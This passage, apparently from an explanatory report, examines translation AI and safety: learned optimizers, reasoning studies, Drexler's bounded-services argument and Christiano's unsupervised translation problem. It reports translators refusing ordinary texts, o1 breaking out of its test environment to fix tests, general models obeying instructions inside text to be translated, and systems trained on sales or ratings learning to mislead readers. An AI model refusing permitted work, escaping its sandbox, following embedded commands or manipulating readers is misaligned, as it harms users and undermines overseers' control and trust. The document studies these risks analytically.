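Vasileva and Sim labelled 54 such refusals and other additions in a set of 4,901 translations. They had chosen translations with very low or perfect scores, so the count can't be used to estimate how often these outputs occur. The *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026) treats refusals and irrelevant or incomplete outputs as "blockers", because they prevent researchers from seeing whether the model could have handled the difficult text.

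Some additions are much harder to notice. In another of Vasileva and Sim's examples, an English sentence describes "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" as a threat to peace. The Dutch translation names the country as North Korea. That may be a good guess, but the country is not named in the English sentence, and adding it could be politically sensitive. The model's world knowledge led it to add information the writer had not given.

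Tencent examined 5,000 translations of real-world texts by the largest translation model of its previous generation and found omissions or additions in 21.2% of them. *Hy-MT3* reports that the new generation reduced this share by 74%.

Developers can also check the output before users see it. Vasileva and Sim tried a program that matches the words of a translation with those of the source and flags any run of two or three words without a counterpart. Outright refusals and long explanations are fairly easy to catch. Short additions are harder to catch because a good translator sometimes adds words too, for example to spell out an abbreviation foreign readers would not know.

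## Does varied input push a translator towards internal search?

A translator would be a learned optimizer if its network compared candidate wordings against an internal standard. Hubinger and colleagues argue that varied training makes such internal search more likely. Translation is an interesting case because a translator has one task but receives texts on any subject.

### The argument from variety

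Training can fill a network with fixed rules that usually give good answers, or it can produce a network that works out an answer each time. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. For chess and Go, the best programs in 2019 combined learned rules with code, written by engineers, that searched through possible moves. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that a network trained to play chess well without such code would have to learn something similar to this search itself.

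They think search has an advantage in such games because the positions are so varied. Training has to prepare rules in advance for every position, whereas a search can concentrate on the current one, even if it is completely new. They express this in a toy model with N situations, each of which needs completely different behaviour. Training has a total optimization power of P bits, where one bit is enough to halve the number of options. Producing a network that can apply x bits of search costs f(x), and training spends the rest on rules, divided among the situations. The power applied to each situation is then

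(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

Training favours the value of x that maximises this total. The power spent on rules shrinks as N grows, but x does not, because the network can use its whole search ability in every situation. The table uses invented values, with P = 1,000 and f(x) = x².

| Situations (N) | Best amount of search (x) | Total power per situation | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 500.5 | 500 |
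| 20 | 10 | 55 | 50 |
| 60 | 30 | 31.7 | 16.7 |

With 2 situations, search is hardly worth learning. With 60, it does nearly all the work.

Hubinger and colleagues warn that the model relies on questionable simplifications. For translation, the most doubtful is the assumption that every situation needs completely different behaviour. A recipe and a court ruling share most of their grammar and many of their words. If one set of rules served all 60 situations, N would effectively be 1, and the best amount of search would fall to half a bit.

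Their other argument, about compression, is that training tends to favour simple solutions, and a method for finding answers can be simpler than a list of them. A general method for solving any maze, for example, takes much less information to describe than every turn in a long one. They expect this effect to be strongest where the details vary widely but one broad strategy always works, as in chess.

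That description seems to fit translation. However, while a chess program needs little stored information to recognise a win, a translation model must store what both idioms mean to judge whether *casser sa pipe* is a good translation of "kick the bucket". It would need that information even if it searched for translations.

### What a restricted task restricts

Hubinger and colleagues tentatively propose making learned optimizers less likely by building separate AI services, so that the tasks "on which AI systems are trained [are] highly restricted". They give no experimental evidence that this would work.

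The proposal is about how a system is trained, so a network trained only on parallel text satisfies it. A general language model doesn't, even if its users only ever ask for translations, because it was also trained on programs, mathematics and much else. If that training produced a search procedure, the model would still contain it when translating, though it might not use it.

Restricting training to translation would also leave another source of pressure towards internal search in place. People write both sides of parallel text, and much of it describes people with goals. Predicting people may require a model to reason about their goals, as translating Winograd's sentence about the councilmen does to some extent. Hubinger and colleagues think a model could reuse this ability for a search of its own.

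### Two predictions for translators

Translation has low task diversity but high instance variation, so the prediction depends on which of them matters.

| | If task diversity matters | If instance variation matters |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated translation systems | Learned rules, with little or no search | Internal search, if the texts are varied enough |
| General language models | More search, because of their other tasks | Search that translation itself encourages |
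| Extra computation during translation | Little benefit | Clear benefit, especially on unfamiliar texts |

Results from older dedicated systems fit the first prediction better. The translators that Emelin and Sennrich tested had learned from large amounts of varied text, yet they did no better than chance on sentences like the one about the trophy and the suitcase. They had not learned to compare two sizes, which is much simpler than searching among translations.

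One likely reason is that such sentences are rare. In the toy model, training improves performance in the worst situation. Hubinger and colleagues note that their general argument also applies to average performance, which is closer to what developers train translators for. But an average weights each situation by how often it occurs, so even extremely varied texts can put little pressure on a translator to handle the few sentences that ordinary rules get wrong.

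### More facts or more computation

A model can handle some kinds of variety just by storing more knowledge. Translating "The batter was caught at silly mid-off" requires knowing that silly mid-off is a fielding position in cricket, close to the batter. Text about another sport would require other facts, but the model could use them in the same way.

Other texts pose a new problem each time. In the musical *My Fair Lady*, Eliza Doolittle practises a vowel she mispronounces by repeating "The rain in Spain stays mainly in the plain." A translator needs a line that fits the tune and repeats a vowel. The German version is *Es grünt so grün, wenn Spaniens Blüten blühen* (roughly, "It grows so green when Spain's flowers bloom"), which mentions Spain but not rain. Looking up the English words in a dictionary would not have produced this line. A model trained on the German lyrics can recall it, so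 only a new line of this kind would test whether the model can find a solution.

The trophy sentence is somewhere in between. The model has to work out which object is too large, but it can follow the same steps every time: compare the sizes, choose the noun and match the pronoun's gender to it. It does not have to generate several translations and rank them. So a translator that benefits from more computation is not necessarily searching.

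### Does written reasoning improve translations?

Writing out intermediate steps lets reasoning models try several wordings, and it has greatly improved their results in mathematics and programming. If translation needed much fresh computation, writing out steps should help there too.

Zebaze, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *LLM Reasoning for Machine Translation*, found no significant benefit from reasoning before translating. They had six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 translate from English into ten languages, with up to 3,500 tokens of reasoning and with none. The difference in MetricX, an error score from 0 to 25, was usually less than half a point, and slightly favoured translating without reasoning. For the largest model's translations into German, the scores were 1.09 with reasoning and 1.07 without.

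They also trained a small Gemma model to translate from English into Xhosa. Training it to explain its steps before translating, in any of six styles, gave slightly worse results than training it on translations alone. But reasoning that contained draft translations improved results by up to 3.5 BLEU points.

But the drafts were sometimes better than the translations in the training data. When the researchers trained the model directly on the best version of each translation, without any reasoning, BLEU rose from about 14 to 18. Most of the benefit had evidently come from better examples. The exception was one method whose reasoning helped even though it contained only translations of short phrases from the sentence.

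*Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (Rajaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested four reasoning models from 2025 on nine language pairs. The table gives average XCOMET scores out of 100. The last column shows how often "Wait" and "Alternatively" appeared in the reasoning for a text, a sign that the model was considering another possibility.

| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning | Signs of an alternative |
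|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 80.1 | 80.4 | 0.006 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.6 | 79.9 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.9 | 78.7 | 0.107 |
| Command A Reasoning | 77.3 | 78.3 | 1.56 |

Reasoning lowered the score in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and language pair. The exception was Claude's translation into Persian. The models typically divided a text into segments and translated each one without going back to improve earlier ones. Counting two words is a crude measure, since a model can compare alternatives without using either, but the counts agree with what Rajaee and colleagues saw when they read the reasoning.

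To remedy this, the researchers taught a model to draft and revise. A translation model from Cohere first drafted translations of 320,000 documents, revised them for accuracy and then for fluency, and wrote a final version of each. Fewer than 10% of the translations improved substantially. The researchers turned 28,000 of these into examples of reasoning and trained Command A Reasoning on them.

The model's score rose from 77.3 to 82.0 after training on drafts, revisions and final translations. Training on the same final translations alone gave 81.5, so the structured reasoning added only half a point. Even with that reasoning, the model was following a fixed routine for improving one draft rather than searching among many.

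Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Translation with Thought*, provide more direct evidence about what training encourages. They rewarded a model for the quality of its translations in several fields and let it develop its own way of reasoning. Rewarding only the result has led models to reason at length in mathematics and programming, but this model's reasoning shrank to a few stock sentences while its translations improved. In Chinese-to-English translation, three versions of "I will translate this Chinese sentence into English" made up about 73% of the reasoning.

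Varied texts and a reward for good results were therefore not enough to produce visible deliberation. This fits the first prediction, at least for reasoning that a model writes down.

### Harder and longer texts

Average scores can hide a benefit on a few difficult texts. Ye and colleagues compared three versions of a Qwen model on texts they had classified as easy or hard, from fields that were either familiar from training or new. One version was trained on parallel text and translated directly. The other two reasoned first, and one of them also had a prompt about the text's subject area. The scores combine three automatic metrics.

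| Texts | Direct translation | General reasoning | Reasoning about the subject area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar field, easy | 64.9 | 61.5 | 67.4 |
| Familiar field, hard | 61.7 | 56.5 | 62.7 |
| New field, easy | 67.5 | 66.6 | 69.8 |
| New field, hard | 59.1 | 60.6 | 62.5 |

General reasoning helped only with hard texts from new fields, and by just 1.4 points, although this is where fresh computation should help most if variation between inputs matters. Reasoning about the subject area helped everywhere. Ye and colleagues explain that general reasoning tended to miss specialised terms and fixed expressions, so the subject-area prompt may have worked by bringing out knowledge the model already had. With reasoning, the model wrote an average of 558 tokens on the easy texts from familiar fields, compared with 13 for direct translation.

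Reasoning can also help with pronouns that refer to an earlier sentence. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* includes a test in which a French text uses either *rivière* (feminine) or *fleuve* (masculine) for a river, and the model has to choose the version of the next sentence with the matching pronoun. GPT-4o chose correctly in 97% of cases when its prompt set out the reasoning steps, and in 88% to 92% with other prompts. The same steps lowered GPT-4's accuracy from between 90% and 95% to 88%. In a related test where the models wrote the translations themselves, the weakest ones did worse when told to reason.

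Following these steps, the model had to find the noun in the previous sentence. GPT-4o's improvement is good evidence that some sentences benefit from more computation, but the extra computation followed a fixed procedure and needed no search.

In tests by Ye and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 scored 54.0 on literary texts, below the 56.8 of the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3, even though literature should suit search better because a translator often has to weigh a natural phrase against a striking one. Their own 14-billion-parameter model, trained to reason briefly about easy texts and at length about hard ones, scored 58.1. These scores partly measure similarity to a reference translation, so an inventive solution may lower the score.

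Other researchers are more optimistic about reasoning in translation. Zebaze and colleagues cite work in which reasoning models did well on stylised texts and whole documents. According to *Better Literary Translation* (2026), several teams now train models to reason at length about literary texts. But the paper's own models skip long reasoning so that they can translate in real time.

Longer reasoning does not always improve a translation. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) reports that general models soon stopped improving as they reasoned for longer, while models trained for a particular field kept improving up to a point. Forcing any model to keep reasoning by inserting the word "wait" made its translations worse.

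Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. The two highest-scoring general models in Tencent's 2026 comparison of translators both used reasoning. The comparison did not include the same models without reasoning, so it is unclear how much reasoning contributed.

### Why written reasoning is indirect evidence

A network performs a long series of calculations before it produces each token, and none of them appear in the text. During these calculations, it might compare several translations of a phrase and output only the one it ranks highest. Writing out its reasoning would then add little, which is also what researchers would see if the network did not search at all.

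The opposite mistake is also possible, because a model could write down three alternatives and choose one when its internal calculations had already settled the choice. Zebaze and colleagues cite experiments on other tasks in which the accuracy of the written steps had little to do with whether the answer was correct.

The reasoning studies are stronger evidence against long searches than against short ones. A network has a fixed number of layers to calculate each token, but it can carry out a longer calculation by building on what it has already written. Hubinger and colleagues also expect search to be easier for systems that can store intermediate results. If good translation usually required a long search, letting models write out intermediate steps should have helped more than it did. A brief comparison of two or three words could still fit within the network's layers.

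### Search that engineers add

Search is easy to find in the programs built around translation models. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) examines a simple version. A model writes several independent translations y₁, y₂ and so on of a source text x, and a second model Q estimates the quality of each. The program returns

y* = the yᵢ with the highest Q(x, yᵢ)

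The whole program therefore meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, even if neither model does alone. Users can increase the number of candidates, but this requires more computation.

Many entries in the 2026 competition are more elaborate. Machine Translate's programme lists Samsung's Relay-MT, which combines several language models working as agents, and AdaptiveMT, which divides the translation of a document among a controller, an executor and a reducer. Wayfinder combines several translations and then checks the result. "LAND", another paper on the programme, is about learning how many candidates to draw.

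Engineers can inspect this kind of search by reading the rejected translations and their scores, and they can replace the model that assigns the scores. Hubinger and colleagues also think that building search into a system may reduce how much the network benefits from learning a search of its own.

A network can still learn the results of such a search. Dhankhar and colleagues trained their pronoun model on the winning candidates, which teaches it to write a similar translation at the first attempt. But a network can learn to produce these translations without learning how to search for them, just as a student can memorise good chess openings without calculating the moves.

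### Looking for search inside a translator

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger gave a practical reason for defining an optimizer by its internal workings. Training selects the internals, so without knowing what an optimizer looks like inside, it is hard to estimate how likely training is to produce one.

Convincing evidence of internal search in a translator would show that the network represents several possible translations before it chooses one, and that some internal quantity ranks them. Changing that quantity should change the choice. The same mechanism should also work on unfamiliar texts, since a ranking that works only for memorised phrases could be a collection of stored rules.

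Researchers have found related abilities in networks trained on other tasks. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes a chess network whose internal states contain information about the best moves up to three turns ahead (counting each player's turn separately), and a network that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban and represents a sequence of future pushes. In *Unlocking the Future* (2024), language models solving block-stacking puzzles represented a few of their next decisions, but less accurately when the puzzle required more steps. *ParaScopes* (2025) counts a study of planning in poems among the strongest evidence that language models plan ahead.

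How far ahead a model plans seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compared small artificial tasks. A model's early calculations related mainly to the next few tokens when it produced strings that followed grammatical rules, but contained information about much later tokens when it had to find a path. Ordinary translation may be closer to the grammatical task, because the source text supplies most of the content, while translating a rhyme may be closer to finding a path.

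A network can look ahead without searching. It might represent a future word because it has learned that this word usually follows, without considering any others.

Research on translation inside language models has focused on other questions. In *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) traced how models translate single words. Fewer than 5% of the attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, had a significant effect. Some of these focused on the source word and others on the label for the target language. When the model translated between two languages other than English, its later layers went through an English-like stage.

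Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, extended this work to whole sentences in 20 translation directions. They gave models example translations, then replaced these either with translations into the wrong languages or with unrelated sentences in the right one. They restored the activity of one head at a time and found one small group of heads for the target language and a separate one for preserving the meaning. Adding the typical activity of about 1% of the heads from each group made a model translate without an instruction about as well as it did with one.

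This identifies the components that set the task, but not how the model chooses among possible wordings. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) examines how attention heads in four language models connect related words across sentences, which doesn't explain that choice either. Nobody seems to have tested a translator directly for competing candidates and an internal score used to choose between them.

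To test for internal search, researchers could start by giving the translator a new line in the style of "The rain in Spain". They could look for several possible rhyme words inside the network before it begins its translation, then suppress the leading one. If the network searches, it should switch to the next best word and build a different line around it. If it produces a literal translation instead, it is more likely relying on stored patterns. A network that searches should also rank the same words differently when the instruction puts meaning ahead of sound.

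## Is a translation service with broad knowledge still bounded and safe?

Nobody yet knows whether any machine translation system searches internally for its translations. The best-known argument that translation is safe doesn't depend on this, because Drexler based the argument on the task and left open how the system performs it.

### Drexler's argument

Limiting what an AI system knows is one way to limit what it can do. A program that knows no chemistry can't help anyone make a poison. Drexler thought such limits could be useful for other tasks, but a general translator has to handle texts about sport, technical subjects, human motives and foreign customs. He expected developers to have strong incentives to keep adding knowledge, and thought translation would benefit even from superhuman knowledge of the world.

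Strictly separating knowledge by subject would not work well either. A module for translating chemistry textbooks would do better if it could draw on modules trained on mathematics, and translating a history of chemistry requires knowledge of both chemistry and general history. Drexler therefore expected developers to divide up knowledge in whatever way improved the translations, without trying to limit the knowledge available to any module.

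He looked for the limits in the task instead. A translation system takes in one string of characters and returns another, and then the episode is over. If developers train it for both quality and efficiency, he argued, it will spend its computation only on translating. Drexler put this in words, but a simple formula captures the idea:

R = Q(x, y) − λ × C

Here R is the score that training is meant to raise, Q(x, y) is the quality of y as a translation of x, C is the amount of computation, and λ is the penalty for each unit of it. With λ at 0.1, ten units of computation carry a penalty of 1 point, so using them to understand a chemistry text is worthwhile if it raises the quality by 3 points. Using ten units to plan how to obtain more computers carries the same penalty but doesn't improve the translation, so training would tend to eliminate such planning.

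The score also covers only one text at a time. Safety researchers worry that a system with almost any long-term goal would have reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. Neither would raise a translator's score, because nothing that happens after it returns a translation counts toward that score.

The training examples, the scoring and the limits on computation define the translation task implicitly, so developers don't have to define it formally. People and other systems design and train the translator, so it doesn't need to improve itself. They can also test the finished version before anyone uses it.

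Drexler concluded that developers can limit a system's behaviour without limiting its knowledge. He left open how many other tasks are like translation in this respect. He expected broad knowledge to be harmless in itself for tasks ranging from driving cars to engineering a city's transport. But he thought similar knowledge could create enormous risks in an autonomous corporation that pursued profit without constraint. The corporation and the translation system might understand equally well what makes people sign contracts, but only the corporation would have a reason to use that knowledge to get people to sign.

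The argument is convincing against the claim that broad knowledge always makes a system dangerous, since one counterexample is enough. It is weaker as a prediction about a particular network, because the formula describes what training rewards, and a network can acquire traits that barely affect its score, possibly including the internal objective of a learned optimizer. The penalty on computation also does little to remove skills that the network never uses while translating.

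### A general model in a limited role

Drexler wrote his report before general language models took over translation. In 2023, he said he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas a single language model can translate, summarise, write programs and answer medical questions. He did not think this refuted his argument. Developers adapt such models to particular jobs through further training and prompts, which he took as evidence that general abilities can support focused roles. He described the resulting focus as flawed but still bounded.

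*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years after the report on comprehensive AI services (CAIS), explains why developers stopped building a new model for each task. If automating any task from scratch costs $1 trillion, automating translation, driving and stacking boxes costs $3 trillion. If a general model instead costs $999 billion to build and $1 billion to adapt to each task, all three cost $1.002 trillion, and a fourth adds only $1 billion. The essay predicts that specialised versions will survive because they are cheaper to run, and suggests that translation needs far less computation than running a company.

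If most services come from a few general models, a fault in one model may reappear in every service built on it. The essay adds that having so few developers of these models makes the technology easier to control, which may roughly offset this risk.

A general model can also mistake text it should translate for instructions it should follow. Suppose a Spanish customer writes to a wholesaler, *Cancelen el pedido si no llega antes del viernes* (Cancel the order if it does not arrive before Friday). A network trained only on parallel text treats this as a sentence to translate. A general model has also learned to follow instructions, and it receives the customer's sentence in the same prompt as the request to translate it. This seems to be why Google Translate sometimes answered its input in early 2026. Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026)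 reports that this happened in the service's new Advanced mode but not in its Classic mode.

The consequences were small because the service could only display text. If the wholesaler's translator also had access to the ordering system, the same confusion could lead it to cancel an order. A specialist such as Tower+, which keeps its general abilities, is therefore much less risky in a program that only shows its output to a reader.

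Drexler did not find language models entirely reassuring. They can play many characters, including an AI that proposes to conquer the world, and he thought they might have made general agents easier to build than he had expected.

### Text that works through its readers

A translator that only returns text still influences what its readers do. Drexler recognised this problem for oracles, hypothetical AI systems that only answer questions. Their clients act on the answers, which can blur the line between an oracle and an agent. Gwern makes the same point about Google Maps in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The program only displays routes, but so many drivers follow them that it changes traffic patterns, and choosing the best route for each driver can make traffic worse for everyone.

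A popular translator could have similar effects. If it refers to every doctor of unknown sex as a man, it does so in texts that millions of people read. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, also notes that people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it. Many users of a translator can't check its translations at all because they don't understand the original.

Whether a system learns to exploit its influence depends partly on whether training rewards the effects on readers. Drexler explained this using advice. Suppose that a system earns a reward when its client achieves a good result, and that nothing happens if the client ignores the advice. The expected reward is

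P(client accepts) × V

where V is the value of the result if the client accepts. Training can raise this product by improving the advice or by making it more persuasive. If developers reward V alone, persuasion gains nothing. A system could then offer several options with their costs and risks, and have no reason to push the client towards any of them.

A translation system can be trained for accuracy or for its effect on readers. Suppose a shop needs product descriptions in German. When the translation accurately says that a battery lasts about six hours, 10% of readers buy the product, but 15% buy it when the translation says the battery lasts all day. A system trained on sales would learn to write the false version, while one trained on accuracy, as judged by bilingual readers, would learn to write the true one. Both systems take in text and return text, so the format doesn't reveal which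 objective the developers used.

The length of an episode also matters. Gwern cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's concern that an oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy questions. If developers scored a translator on its average quality over a month, it could gain by discouraging users from sending it poems. It could not gain this way if training compared different translations of the same text, since the text's difficulty would be the same for each.

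Drexler did not expect developers to always choose the safer objective. He warned that competition often favours systems that manipulate people's choices, and that it already did in 2019. Translation companies face a mild form of this temptation when they train on their users' ratings. Users who can't read the source text can rate how well a translation reads, but they have little basis for rating its accuracy.

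### Why companies want systems that act

Gwern argues that AI tools that only supply information will lose out to agents that act for themselves. Much of the argument concerns speed. Improving one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to take up most of the time. If a step takes up a share p of the total and becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

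times as fast. Suppose that an employee spends 30 minutes translating a complaint and 30 minutes settling it. Here p is 0.5, so even instant translation only doubles the speed. To go faster, the company has to automate the settlement too. In Gwern's view, this is what customers want anyway, just as drivers want to reach their destination and not merely to receive good directions.

People may also stop being useful as supervisors. Humans who played chess with computer help at first improved on the programs' choices. By around 2007, according to Gwern, they were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square. Translation may not have reached this point, since machine translations corrected by people led the automatic ranking of the 2026 competition.

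DeepL, known for translation, has moved in the direction Gwern predicted. Tech.eu's *DeepL launches debut AI agent* (2025) reports that the agent could gather information for sales teams, process invoices, and handle the translation and approval of documents. Some customers were already testing it. The agent uses a virtual keyboard, browser and mouse, and DeepL says it can plan work, make decisions and carry them out from start to finish. ITdaily's *DeepL Tests Autonomous AI Agent for Business Workflows* adds that DeepL designed it to learn from interactions and adapt to its users' habits. The agent lacks the fixed output and separate episodes that Drexler's argument relies on.

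But the agent is a separate product. A company can sell an agent that sends texts to a translator without giving the translator any new powers. DeepL's decision is good evidence that companies want to sell more than translation, but weaker evidence that translation must be done by an agent.

Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system can learn and reason better if it chooses what to examine, how long to compute and which data to collect. An agent can always decide not to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool, and sometimes better. When translating, for example, Hofstadter had to search the web to find out what a *nan shufang xingzou* was, and a translator that can ask whether a nurse is a man doesn't have to guess.

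These useful actions require very little power. Looking up a term requires access to a database, and asking a question requires a place for the user to reply. Gwern also counts attention as an action, because the network selects which parts of its input to focus on, so in this sense Transformer translators have always acted. The argument gives developers good reasons to let translators choose how they work, but not to let them carry out instructions in the text they translate.

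Some arguments about tools apply to planners much more than to translators. *Tools want to become agents* considers an AI that has to find the best plan for achieving a goal with its controller's resources. The AI is one of those resources, and possibly the most effective, so the best plan may give it a larger role. A translator does not look for plans of its own. If it translated a business plan and added a role for itself, the translation would be wrong.

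*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that engineers can't make a model a docile tool just by wishing it were one. It says that models become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, and that laboratories are building agents because users want them. One of its examples is OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. That was a technical computer task, so it is weak evidence of how a model behaves when it translates. It is more relevant to translation services built on general models that have also learned to do such tasks.

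### Can services remain separate?

Drexler's wider proposal needs many bounded services that can together do the work of a general agent. Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, accepted that developers can train many services to attend only to the current task. His main objection was that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

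Ngo, an AI safety researcher, doubted that complex tasks divide neatly. While writing an essay about Drexler's ideas, he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and revise it as he went. He didn't see how one service could form this impression and another write the essay. Literary translation can also require an overall impression of the text. A translator working on a French version of an English novel has to decide when two friends switch from the polite *vous* to the familiar *tu*, and the best moment may depend on a quarrel ten chapters later.

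He also expected services that need similar abilities to merge, because people use mostly the same faculties for everything they do. Translation supports this prediction, since understanding a complaint helps with translating, summarising and answering it, and the same general model can now do all three. Ngo thought that a merged system that also learned new tasks quickly would no longer be a service in Drexler's sense, though he complained that the word was fuzzy. One model can translate in one program and act as an agent in another, so whether it is still a service depends on whether the word refers to the model or to the way a company uses it.

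He was more worried about the system that would coordinate the services. It would need broad knowledge, superhuman planning and enough time to carry out complex plans. People might also give it more and more control. A chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategic advice serves little purpose, and the company might end up with an AI system pursuing an open-ended goal, such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this was dangerous. A translator's safety is poor evidence that such a system would be safe, because a translator doesn't run for long episodes or have authority over other services.

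Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, agreed with Drexler that collections of separate services would come before a single general agent. But he predicted that, with enough data and computation, a single system trained as a whole would outperform these collections on most tasks. He also thought closer integration would make systems harder to monitor. People can read an English message that one service sends another, but they may not be able to interpret a list of numbers that two networks have learned to exchange.

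Drexler replied that skills such as ancient Greek, organic synthesis and traffic planning have few direct links, so combining them would gain little. Translation fits this argument poorly, because a translator may need knowledge of any of these subjects. The success of general models in translation also supports Shah's prediction, although some of the strongest entries in the 2026 competition, such as Wayfinder, again divide the work into separate steps.

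Shah distinguished a system's structure from its goals. Even a single system that nobody can interpret might have no long-term goals, and he thought it reasonable to expect that a system specialised for a bounded task would not search broadly for long-term plans. He still worried about learned optimizers and about systems that learn or plan during use. A translator that stays the same after training and retains nothing from each text is less worrying. One that keeps notes about its clients between jobs still only translates, but its episodes are no longer fully separate.

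### When nobody can check the translation

A translator can keep to its task and still give its users a false account of a text. Paul Christiano (2020), in *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem*, imagined developers who have plenty of text in English and in Klingon, an alien language, but no translations and nobody who speaks both. They train a language model on all of this text, and it becomes fluent in both languages. The model has probably learned a lot about what Klingon phrases mean, but it is unclear how to train it to express this knowledge in English.

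Researchers had already developed ways to learn translation without parallel text. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, found them impressive but doubted that they used everything a model had learned. He also wanted a model to explain phrases that have no good translation and to indicate any uncertainty. For example, it might output that a word refers to a small animal, probably something like a frog.

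Developers often train language models on human ratings, but here the raters don't know Klingon and can't tell which of two explanations is right. Suppose that, given everything the model has learned, *qapla* is 80% likely to mean "minor success" and 20% likely to mean "great success", but raters choose "great success" 60% of the time because it makes a better story. Training on their ratings would push the model towards the less likely translation. The model would still take in one string and return another, in separate episodes, with no access to anything else.

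Christiano considered whether debate could help. In this proposed method, two models argue for different answers and a person judges between them. The evidence about *qapla* would be weak hints spread over many phrases. To interpret each phrase, the debaters would have to agree on the meaning of its other words, which might be just as hard to settle. The models might also be unable to point to the evidence, just as Spanish speakers can't list all the sentences from which they learned a word.

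His tentative solution uses a second model, called a helper:

1. The helper explains Klingon phrases to a person.
2. The person uses these explanations to predict the next word in a Klingon text.
3. Developers train the helper to make the person's predictions more accurate.
4. The person then uses the helper to judge proposed translations, and the developers train a translator on these judgments.

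People can check predictions against the Klingon text without knowing the language. Misleading explanations should lead to worse predictions.

But a helper could also improve the predictions without explaining the text correctly. In the discussion below the essay, one commenter imagined a list of fruit in which the next word is the Klingon for "pineapple". The helper could tell the person the next word, or invent a false story about the text that leads to the same guess. Christiano had recognised that the helper might just become another copy of the language model. Preventing this would require a reliable way to favour helpers that really explain the text, but he knew of none and called the whole scheme a vague hope.

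Another commenter suggested starting with an English text whose opening already has a Klingon translation. The translator translates the rest, and the language model measures how surprising this continuation is, given the Klingon opening. Developers then train the translator to make its continuations less surprising. This might work well for much of a text, since nonsense would be surprising. It would be less reliable for *qapla*, because a Klingon story can continue naturally with either a great success or a minor one.

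For most pairs of human languages, developers can avoid Christiano's problem by paying bilingual people to check a sample of translations. This is harder for languages with few speakers, and it doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether a particular translation is right. Christiano was more concerned about tasks in which no human has the relevant knowledge. If a model predicts, for reasons no human can check, that a business plan will make money, the user may have to choose between trusting it and falling behind competitors. Developers could instead judge the model by its profits, but rewarding results brings back the danger that the model will learn to manipulate people or the measurements.

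### What rests on the model, the training and the permissions

The letter about the order shows how a translation service can fail in three separate places.

| Part of the service | What it should provide | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Knowledge of what the customer means | It takes *pedido* (an order for goods) in its other sense, a request |
| Training | An objective of conveying that meaning faithfully | The translation leaves out the threat to cancel because readers prefer friendly letters |
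| Permissions | Limits on what the output can cause | The output goes straight to a program that cancels the order |

A translation's accuracy depends on the model's knowledge, and Drexler's argument gives no reason to restrict that knowledge. But whether the model has hidden objectives also depends on what is inside it, and neither a text format nor a lack of permissions can guarantee that it has none. Restricting permissions only limits what a model with a hidden objective could do.

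Honesty and attention to the task depend mainly on training. Developers have to reward faithful translations, even when the content is unpleasant, and teach the model to translate commands in the source rather than follow them. They can do this only as well as they can recognise a faithful translation, which is why Christiano's case is difficult.

Permissions are the easiest part to inspect, because engineers set them. An operator can confirm that a translator has no access to the ordering system without understanding the translator's neural network. Operators can add human checks to systems that do act. ITdaily reports that managers can monitor DeepL's agent, intervene in its work and require approval for certain actions. But if a manager can't read Spanish and relies on the agent's own translation of the customer's letter, the approval offers little protection against a mistranslation.

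An independent translation would be a better check. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler proposes organising powerful AI in a similar way. Models compete to suggest and criticise plans, people choose among the plans, and specialised systems carry out bounded tasks with defined authority and resources. He argues that such a system can be trustworthy even if some of its parts are not, though he still counts deceptive models and human misuse as real risks. The checks need to be independent, because two translators built on the same general model may misread *pedido* in the same way.

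A translation service that can only return text can still cause harm if people rely on its translations. If it gets the dose wrong in a medical leaflet, a patient may take too much.
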